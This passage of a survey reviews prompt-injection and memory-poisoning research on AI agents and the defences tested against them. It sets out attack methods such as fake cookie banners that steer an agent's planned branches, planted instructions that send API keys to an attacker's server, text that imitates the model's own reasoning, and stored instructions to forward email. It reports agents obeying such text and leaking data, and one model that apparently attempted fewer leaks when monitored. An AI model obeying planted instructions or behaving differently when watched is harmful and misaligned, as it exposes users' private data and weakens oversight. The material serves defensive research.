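*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write the complete plan before anything looks at the screen. The plan contains a branch for each situation the planner expects. At each branch point, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the software follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches in plans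 for AgentDojo.

The method was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an unprotected agent, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

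Foerster and colleagues also got around the design with an attack they call branch steering. An attacker puts a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the fake one and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried two defences, checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both. They had left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to write for clicks.

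Other designs let the planner see the screen with the untrusted parts covered. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) guarantees security only for tasks that don't require untrusted content. For other tasks, the planner can ask a quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, and it receives free text only if the user approves it. This approach relies on website owners to mark untrusted content. *Secure-CUA* (2026) instead uses hand-written rules for each application, such as one that covers the comments on a forum.

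Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, which covers the whole screen by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. If a rule is missing, the agent loses some information but isn't exposed to an attack. A model writes the rules from the page's structure without seeing its text. On 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules revealed no free text from outsiders. When the researchers had a model mark the untrusted parts instead, 37% to 44% of outsiders' free text on web pages stayed visible. But SA-CUA also covered 56% to 77% of the trusted material on those pages.

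SA-CUA can also check an untrusted value against an independent source. A component that hasn't seen the value works out what it should be, and ordinary software compares the two. In the example, the address in the hostile email would have to match Dana's entry in the user's contact book. The attacker can make this check fail, but can't make it accept a different address.

The researchers compared SA-CUA with an ordinary agent and with Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner:

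| | Ordinary agent | CaMeL version | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, 65 scenarios | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| User's task completed in those scenarios | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| Tasks completed without attack, OSWorld (36 tasks) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Tasks completed without attack, web (99 tasks) | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

No attack on SA-CUA succeeded in the other 120 scenarios either. In 78 of them, the attacker supplied a false value of the right type, such as a lookalike email address, which restricting the answer's form would not catch. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

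SA-CUA protects integrity by stopping outsiders from controlling the agent's actions, but it doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still disclose private information by mistake, for instance in a public post. It also treats GitHub as a reliable reference even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. Some conditions can't be checked independently. If the user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, the only evidence may be the seller's description.

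### Labels that last between sessions

In the earlier hotel research example, a note saved on Monday carried a planted instruction into Thursday's session with the tax files. To stop this, the system has to keep the note labeled as untrusted in memory.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that does this. Like CaMeL, it writes a complete plan for each request before it reads anything. It then stores each resulting value with its labels and a description that the planner wrote before seeing the value. For later requests, the planner sees only the descriptions. If the plan needs a stored value, the software retrieves it with its original labels. Thursday's planner would see a description of the note about hotels, but never the planted instruction.

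SPA also protects against false values that contain no instruction. If an agent saves an invoice with an attacker's bank account on Monday and the user asks it to pay that invoice on Tuesday, the software refuses the payment because the account number is still untrusted. FIDES does not stop information from leaking through the agent's choice of action. SPA addresses this by applying the label of a condition to every action that depends on it.

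These checks reduced the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. When Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into series of two to five requests, so that later requests relied on stored results, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that used the output of an untrusted tool in a more sensitive action.

The attack success rate on the original tasks was 0.4% without label checks and 0% with them. On the split tasks, it was 0.3% and 0.2%, so the labels had few successful attacks left to prevent in either case. Writing the plan in advance may have stopped most attacks, but the experiment had no ordinary agent for comparison. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of instructions hidden in memory. Their results are much stronger evidence of the labels' drawbacks than of the protection they provide.

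Under SPA's rules, a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted. If an assistant combined all its memories from many conversations into one profile of the user, a single hostile email could make the entire profile untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) therefore labels each memory item separately, so that one untrusted item doesn't restrict the whole session.

The labels also need protection. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent* doesn't secure its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could mark a hostile entry as trusted. Sorting memories by role is a simpler measure, but *From Storage to Steering* (2026) found that it only reduced attacks in which stored text changes the agent's choice of tools.

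## Controlled experiments on data theft through agents

The designs above assume that a model will sometimes obey a planted instruction. Researchers have tested ordinary agents in simulated workplaces with invented secrets, measuring how often the agents obey such instructions and how often private data then leaks. The results range from no leaks to a leak in every run, depending on the model, the tools, the attack and what the researchers count as success.

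### AgentDojo

Many of these experiments build on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent simulated accounts for office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each test, the agent works on one of 97 user tasks and receives a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) counts 629 such test cases. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refused every task would never leak data.

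*PACE* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended Qwen-3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded in 37.4% of the paper's AgentDojo cases. Switching on either of two components of the paper's defence reduced that rate to zero.

These figures cover more than data theft, since some of AgentDojo's attacks aim for a bank transfer instead. Each attack also begins and ends in one session, so the benchmark can't measure how much memory adds to the risk.

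### Leaks that the answer does not show

An agent can leak data while completing the user's task, so its final answer is poor evidence of what it did. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) instead counted the web requests that reached a server they controlled. Their agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. It could make web requests, and its prompt contained an API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the program running the agent fetched the page automatically.

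The researchers planted an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. They also varied how the agent reached the page and how complicated the instruction was, which gave 16 set-ups with 30 runs each. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). Simple instructions worked in 238 of 240 runs, and longer ones that called for several requests worked in 185 of 240. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

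In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a harmless answer, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed those attacks.

Lan and colleagues then tried several defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, all 30 runs leaked. A warning in the system prompt reduced this to 20, and marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved websites stopped every leak, although the model still tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs.

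Two filters that looked for secrets in web addresses also stopped every leak, but these results are hard to interpret because the model attempted far fewer leaks with the filters on, even though the filters act only on requests it has already made. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such requests when it is monitored, but it's unclear how it would know.

The set-up favoured the attacker, because the key was already in the prompt, so the agent didn't have to find it, and the system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls. The 88.1% figure is therefore weak evidence about commercial assistants. The comparison between defences is more useful, because it shows software outside the model preventing every theft even though the model followed the injected instruction each time.

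### Why models obey

Marking the page as untrusted may have failed because such labels influence models less than developers intend. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so a command in a web page can gain the user's authority by sounding like the user.

Researchers put identical passages under five role labels, such as "user" and "tool". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict each passage's label. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

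They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening and found that the style of the text outweighed its label. The probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled it as the user's text.

The researchers also ran 100 attacks on an agent that could run commands and had access to a file of secrets. The user asked it to summarise a web page, and the attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. An ordinary planted command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When the page also contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Blocking uploads to unknown servers would have stopped these thefts however the model interpreted the text.

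Rewriting the imitation in another style, with the same argument, reduced attack success from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style causes the effect, because little else changed. In another 1,000 theft attempts, success rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, so there could be other causes. A model could also identify a request as coming from a stranger and still treat it as reasonable.

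### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected instruction. It can recognise that the text is a tool result and has no authority, or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack from training. The second way fails against new kinds of attack, and the researchers think current models mostly rely on it.

This limits what a benchmark with fixed attacks can show. If p(a) is the success rate of attack a, and A is the set of attacks that an attacker could try, then a determined attacker can eventually reach

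max p(a), over all a in A

A fixed test measures the success rates of only a few of the attacks available, so its result is a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate. In the test with the file of secrets, trying only the ordinary command would have given a success rate of 0–2% for most models, although another attack on the same agent worked more than half the time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found such a gap for most of the 12 published defences it attacked. Ye and colleagues report that human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The zero in *PACE* may hold up better if it comes from software that restricts the agent's actions, but the AgentDojo cases alone can't establish this. It is also unclear whether developers' own scores would hold up.

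An adaptive test usually assumes an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system and see which attempts fail. Its success rate describes what such an attacker could achieve and doesn't predict how often an ordinary user will lose data.

### Agents with the run of a computer

Niu and colleagues studied agents like OpenClaw, which run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, credentials and outside services. They ran the actual software of three platforms and simulated only the Google services, whereas most benchmarks use a simplified agent that the researchers wrote. They put fake credentials in the agent's working folder and searched nine output channels for them, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and log files.

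The benchmark has 406 tasks. In 100 of them, a document, file or email contains a planted instruction. Another 146 test whether credentials cross a boundary that they shouldn't. The table shows the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded for OpenClaw and for SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added security.

| Model | Injection, OpenClaw | Injection, SeClaw | Credentials, OpenClaw | Credentials, SeClaw |
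|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65.0% | 32.0% | 60.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 26.0% | 67.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 73.0% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 71.0% | 32.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 8.2% | 17.1% |

SeClaw's defences helped the two OpenAI models a lot but didn't help the other three. Niu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how SeClaw sends notifications. On OpenClaw, the model writes a free-form message and may leave out a password, whereas SeClaw requires a tool call with set fields, and some models fill in the password. Using software to remove secrets from messages and logs would not depend on the model's discretion.

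Neither pair of columns measures how often data is stolen. An injection counts as successful if the agent makes the attacker's choice instead of the user's, for example by reporting that a document recommends acceptance when it recommends rejection. Only one of the five groups of injection tasks also involves stealing credentials. In the credential tasks, a password the agent writes to its own log counts as a leak even if no outsider can read the log. Logging the password is still a weakness, because a later request to read the log can expose the password again.

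### Leaks without a planted instruction

An agent can also send private data to the wrong person without an attacker. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 desktop tasks for computer-use agents in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out can cause harm. In 25 of the tasks, the harm is data exfiltration. For example, the user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the organisation, and the document contains confidential credentials.

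Two open models built for computer use, EvoCUA-8B and EvoCUA-32B, leaked data in 24 and 25 of these tasks. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, so the rate for a single run may be lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73% of all 300 tasks, but that figure also covers malware, forgery and misleading pop-ups.

When the researchers rewrote the requests to make the harm explicit, the success rate dropped substantially. The models could recognise a dangerous request but often missed a danger that appeared partway through a task. When they refused, they mostly did so within the first few steps, and they rarely reconsidered later.

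A check on what the message contains and who will receive it could prevent these leaks, but screening documents for hostile instructions would not, because there are none to find.

### Planting, storing, retrieving and acting

A memory attack must complete the four steps described earlier (planting, storing, retrieving and acting), and it fails if any step fails. Researchers therefore learn more by measuring each step than by reporting only the final result.

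Early figures for attack success came from tests that favoured the attacker. The developers of MINJA, an attack carried out by one of the agent's own users, claimed that the agent stored the planted text in over 95% of cases and that the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes MINJA's test settings as largely idealised.

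*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used an outside attacker and measured the steps separately. It joined AgentDojo tasks into long sequences, with a new session for each task. The attacker planted text in a single tool result during the first session and did nothing after that. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, over 93 sequences. The first number in each cell is for a standard text, and the second is for a text that another model had repeatedly revised to suit the memory system.

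| Memory system | Stored (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on (share of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
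| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the planted text. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and some of the text gets lost. The systems differed more at retrieval. Graphiti stored the planted text but returned only short facts about how things relate, which often left out the instruction.

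With the standard text, the agent acted on the injected instruction in about a quarter of the tasks where it was retrieved, though with Mem0 the share was 14%. The main effect of revising the text was to raise this share, which went from 24% to 64% with Letta. These figures measure how often the agent obeyed the attacker's goal, not how often data was stolen.

The attack succeeded less often when the memory already held a lot of other material. The researchers filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations before planting the revised text. Letta's agent never acted on the text, and Memora's did so in 5% of later tasks. But each run was a sequence of many tasks, and the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of Memora's runs. Even a low success rate per task can therefore make at least one successful attack likely over months of use.

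Planted text can also multiply. If the agent obeys a stored instruction, the memory system may record what the agent did as a new memory. With the revised text, 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of planted material included one of these later copies, so deleting the original entry might not end the attack.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests data theft using an assistant built to read and send email. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction, which the assistant stores when the user asks it to read the inbox. After 100 unrelated sessions, the user asks for help with a sensitive matter, such as tax or health, and mentions personal details. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all of those details to the attacker.

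An automated search revised each hostile email for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers tested the best version on new cases, using 60 runs for each figure. Depending on the type of memory, the attacks succeeded in 80–100% of runs against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% against GPT-5-mini. The exact figures and the ranking of memory types are uncertain, because results for two of the types varied widely when the researchers shuffled the order of the harmless sessions.

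The attack did not weaken over the 100 sessions, although extra material had weakened the attacks in *MemoryDojo*. This may be because the search had tuned each email to a particular sensitive topic, so the planted text closely matched the user's question when that topic came up.

### What a model stores and what it does

A model can store an instruction without later obeying it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested this on 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first session, the agent searches a company's documents for compliance rules and saves what it finds. One malicious document contains an instruction to forward outgoing emails to an outside address. Two ordinary sessions follow. In the fourth session, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the outside address.

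Seven models did so in at least 9 of 10 runs, and 11 more did so less often. Most of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models never stored the forwarding instruction as a rule to follow. When they kept the attacker's address at all, it was usually inside a security warning.

In 40 runs each, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the address but never sent anything to it. This was due to the wording of the task rather than resistance to the attack. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no content for it, and the three models had sent almost no email to anyone. Leong therefore ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email. In 20 runs each, GPT-5.4 leaked every time, Haiku 4.5 six times and GPT-5.6 Sol five times.

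For the last two models, the leaks depended on what the agent had stored. In 17 of their 40 runs, memory held an unqualified instruction to forward email, and 11 of those runs leaked. None of the other 23 runs leaked, and in those the memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address.

The experiment shows an association between stored warnings and fewer leaks, but not that the warnings prevented leaks. The model, not Leong, chose what to store in the first session, and whatever made it cautious then may also have made it cautious later. Testing for causation would require randomly placing either an instruction or a warning in memory and then running the same final session. The follow-up was also exploratory, since its prompt was written after the first results were in, and Leong sorted the stored text mainly by keywords.

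The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the samples are too small to estimate its size precisely. If the runs were independent, 11 leaks in 17 runs with an unqualified instruction would be compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 83%, and 0 in 23 runs without one with a rate as high as 14%. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaked in 5 of 5 runs with an unqualified instruction and 0 of 15 without. Haiku 4.5 leaked in 6 of 12 and 0 of 8, which alone would be only marginal evidence.

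The rates also come from a setting in which the agent was almost certain to encounter the attack. Two of the three documents in the document store were malicious, and the user had asked the agent to save any rules it found.

### Labels and limits on memory

Das and colleagues tested four ways to protect an assistant's memory. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the memory was a searchable store of past conversations. The last column is an average over seven kinds of harmless task.

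| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after reading untrusted content | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label memories by origin and restrict sending | 0% | 71% |

The length limit was the weakest defence because the automated search could find shorter attacks. It didn't lower the attack success rate at all when the memory was an explicit list. Storing only the user's messages worked well here, but the assistant could no longer remember its own earlier suggestions.

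The labels stopped every attack on both models. Under this policy, the assistant can't send anything once it has read the inbox or retrieved a memory labeled untrusted in the same session. It therefore can't read a message and reply to it, which is a large part of what people want from an email assistant. The guarantee also holds only if the software keeps track of every label, even when the agent rewrites untrusted text as a new memory.

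Using a memory's origin only to rank it is a weaker defense. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a system that adds a score for how closely a memory matches the question to a score for how trustworthy its source is. An untrusted memory lost at most 0.175 points for its origin, but the planted false statements gained 0.32 by matching the question closely, so they still ranked higher. A heavier penalty would push useful untrusted memories out of the results along with the false ones, so the paper concludes that this kind of scoring has no usable setting. It proposes, but doesn't test, reserving places in the results for trusted memories.

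Removing text of unknown origin before the model reads it is more effective. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), software replaced any content without a valid cryptographic signature with a notice that verification had failed. Across 37 models, attack success fell from 31.2% to 0.88%. The researchers tested single responses to prepared transcripts rather than a running agent. The large drop is also unsurprising, because the software had removed the hostile text. The method can't help when the user wants the assistant to read a stranger's email, because such emails arrive unsigned and would be removed.

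Filters that look for hostile text have a mixed record. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks on memory writes were much less effective against attacks subtler than directly corrupting an entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. SeClaw's memory audit lowered the success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by about one percentage point.

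Leong compared filters in a separate experiment on nine open models. The attack arrived in a document, so filters that inspected the user's request never received it. A small model that inspected the documents was given the malicious one in all 360 runs and never flagged it. Three much larger models judged the same document outside the agent. Each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack document.

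Leong also tried removing unauthorised email addresses from a memory as the agent retrieved it. On three models, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, with 40 runs in each condition. The agent could still use the rest of the memory. Leong tested only a fixed attack, however, and warns that an adaptive attacker could disguise the address.

### Adding or removing one capability

If private data, text from outside sources and a way to send data out are dangerous mainly in combination, then removing one of them and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged should sharply reduce data theft. Few experiments test this directly.

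*Silent Egress* provides the closest test of restricting the outbound channel. Limiting the agent to a list of approved websites reduced leaks from 30 of 30 runs to 0 of 30. The model kept trying to send the data, so the reduction must have come from the restriction on the channel. The attacker's server was not on the list, and the experiment did not test whether an attacker could send the data through an approved site.

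Das and colleagues also tested the attack on an assistant without memory. It succeeded in 5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 80–100% and 15–85% when the assistant had memory. The attack needs memory by design, since it plants an instruction in one session for use in another. The comparison therefore shows that memory makes a new kind of theft possible, but not how much memory adds to the total risk, because an attacker facing an assistant without memory would choose a different attack.

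Leong's experiments show why removing one route may not be enough. GPT-5.1 leaked data in all 50 runs when it could use its memory normally. When Leong removed the tool for recalling memories in the final session, the model still leaked data in 74 of 99 runs, because it searched the company's documents again and found the malicious one. When Leong also removed the search tool, it leaked data in none of 285 runs. The runs with and without the recall tool date from different months and used different settings, so it is uncertain how much removing that tool reduced leaks. The cause of the remaining leaks is clearer, since the logs contain a new document search in all 74 runs.

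Keeping the recall tool but having it return nothing also stopped the leaks, in 210 runs. The model apparently looked for another source only when the tool was missing. This may be specific to one model, but two ways of disabling the same capability can have very different results.

None of these experiments adds a connector to an otherwise unchanged assistant and measures how much more data an attacker can steal. Lahjouji and Colaco also report that no benchmark they surveyed tests an agent across all its data stores under a single privacy policy. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks with each combination of private data, outside text and outbound channel, and let the attacker adapt to each combination. Without such a test, the evidence that combining all three raises the risk comes mostly from reasoning about how the attack works and from experiments that remove a single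 part.

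## Developers' tests of their own models

AI companies also attack their own models before release and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. These tests cover the models people actually use. A developer can also switch its product's safeguards on and off to measure what they add, which outside researchers usually can't do. But the scores are hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 5 alone, Anthropic has reported attack success rates from 0% to 91%, depending on the attacker, the setting and the safeguards.

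### ChatGPT agent in 2025

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent is a useful baseline because it scores data theft separately. The table gives the share of attacks that each agent resisted. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had one version built on GPT-4o and another on o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, o3 | Operator, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks on web pages, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
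| Attacks based on red teaming, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

In OpenAI's tests, its agent resisted nearly all the synthetic attacks. It did somewhat worse on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and much worse on data theft. Of the attacks on data already in the conversation, 22% succeeded, as did 33% of those that required the agent to fetch the data. The second kind of theft should be harder, because it has an extra step at which the agent could stop. OpenAI doesn't explain the result, and the two sets may contain attacks of different strength.

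ChatGPT agent did better than the o3 version of Operator against general attacks in the visual browser but worse against both kinds of data theft. A better overall score therefore doesn't guarantee that private data is safer. OpenAI doesn't report the number of test cases, so the gap between 78% and 80% may be due to chance.

These tests covered only the model. The product had other protections, including filters, confirmation prompts and having memory turned off at launch, so the same attacks would probably have worked less often against real users.

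OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. The test is small, so an agent that leaked data in one out of ten such tasks would still pass all eight 43% of the time.

### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's cards report tests with repeated attempts at each scenario. A scenario is a prepared task with a harmful goal and a place for the attacker's text, and an attempt is one try at reaching that goal. The developer can report the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the second figure can't be lower than the first and is usually much higher.

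According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single attempt against the model on a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards used 14 desktop scenarios, so they are probably shares of scenarios, not of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

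The share of attempts matters most to a provider whose users all receive the same hostile message, while the share of scenarios is more relevant to a person whom an attacker can target repeatedly. Because the tests deliberately expose the agent to attacks, neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user will lose data.

### Browser tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and software checked whether each one had worked. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, first without safeguards and then with a setting called auto mode. In auto mode, a filter inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

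Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, followed the attacker's instructions in 31.5% of attempts, and 81 of the 129 scenarios had at least one success. With auto mode, the rate was 0.08%. There were 1,290 attempts, so that is a single success. Opus 5 was much more resistant on its own, at 3.70% of attempts and 11 scenarios. With auto mode on, no attack against it succeeded. (The results here and below are for models that reason before acting, unless stated otherwise.)

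The last result, a 0% attack success rate in 129 scenarios, applies only to Opus 5 with auto mode, though The Decoder reported it without that condition. Auto mode made a larger difference for Claude Mythos 5, where the attack success rate was also zero with it but 29.7% without it. Claude Cowork always runs at least the filter, so its users never have the unprotected version. A company that builds its own agent on one of these models may have to supply its own safeguards.

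Anthropic's injection results don't include the number of legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, so it's unclear how much useful work the zero cost.

Scores from different tests don't show whether later models resist attacks better or worse. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the attacks it encountered, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5%, but on a different test.

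### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic compares models using a benchmark of indirect prompt injection from the security company Gray Swan. It draws on competitions in which people try to make AI agents take harmful actions that can't be undone, such as sending out private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan built it with several AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, and uses 1,130 attacks from the competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. An older Gray Swan benchmark had become so easy that it no longer distinguished one Claude model from the next.

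Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its injection tests on Fable 5.1, the one available to the public.

The benchmark reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5 in July, this was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

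1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.002 and n = 15, this gives about 3.0%, which is 1.5 times the reported figure. The table shows the same comparison for other models.

| Model | Card | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
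| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula's result is too high every time. Rounding explains the gap for Fable 5.1, whose score is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives 1.0%, as reported. Rounding doesn't fully explain the July result for Opus 5. The lowest rate that rounds to 0.2% is 0.15%, and even that gives 2.2%, which is still too high.

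The rest of the gap probably comes from clustering. Some scenarios are easier to break than others, so successes pile up in a few of them. If scenario i has its own chance of success pᵢ and there are m scenarios, the average chance of a break within n attempts is

(1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

This is never higher than the first formula's estimate for the same average rate, because a second success in the same scenario doesn't raise the figure.

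Suppose that attacks could never succeed in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeeded 5.6% of the time in the other one. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%. With 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once in the weak scenario 58% of the time, and the average over all 28 would be 2.1%, close to the figure for Opus 5. Other patterns would fit too, and Anthropic doesn't publish results for each scenario.

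The gap between the measured success rate and the simple formula's prediction can become much larger with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

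In the July card's desktop tests of Opus 5, all the successful attacks were in one of the 14 scenarios. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. That is about 15 successes, so the attack success rate in that one scenario was about 7.5%. If the rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, Shade would have been expected to succeed at least once in about nine of them.

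When successful attacks cluster in one scenario, the average success rate stays low, but the risk is higher for a user whose tasks resemble that scenario. Clustering also makes the 2,800 attempts weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 14 scenarios. More attempts at the same 14 would be little help in predicting the results in a new one.

### Comparisons between companies

In the July card, Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another company, and attackers broke it within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, to 43.9% for Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. In September, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the others at 9.2%, and most of the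 rest were between 24% and 53%.

These comparisons are fairly good evidence that recent Claude models resist this set of attacks better than competing models do. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed specifically to stop prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude.

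The choice of attacks matters more, because competitors tailor their attacks to the models in a competition, and those models then tend to score worse on the resulting benchmark. The July card warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable for this reason, and the September card leaves out models that were attacked in the competition. Fable 5.1's score therefore measures its resistance to attacks developed on other models, and an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

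The scores that companies publish for their own models are even harder to compare. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 with the safety documents of three other companies. Anthropic had tested four settings (tool use, coding, desktop and browser) and reported results from repeated attempts for some of them. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks delivered through connectors. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo.

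OpenAI's test of connectors is the closest to the attack on a mailbox or cloud drive. But a single score on known attacks doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts, or what a new attack would do. Companies that publish less also avoid headlines about figures like 31.5%, so a product isn't necessarily safer because its developer hasn't published a bad result.

### Why one model has many scores

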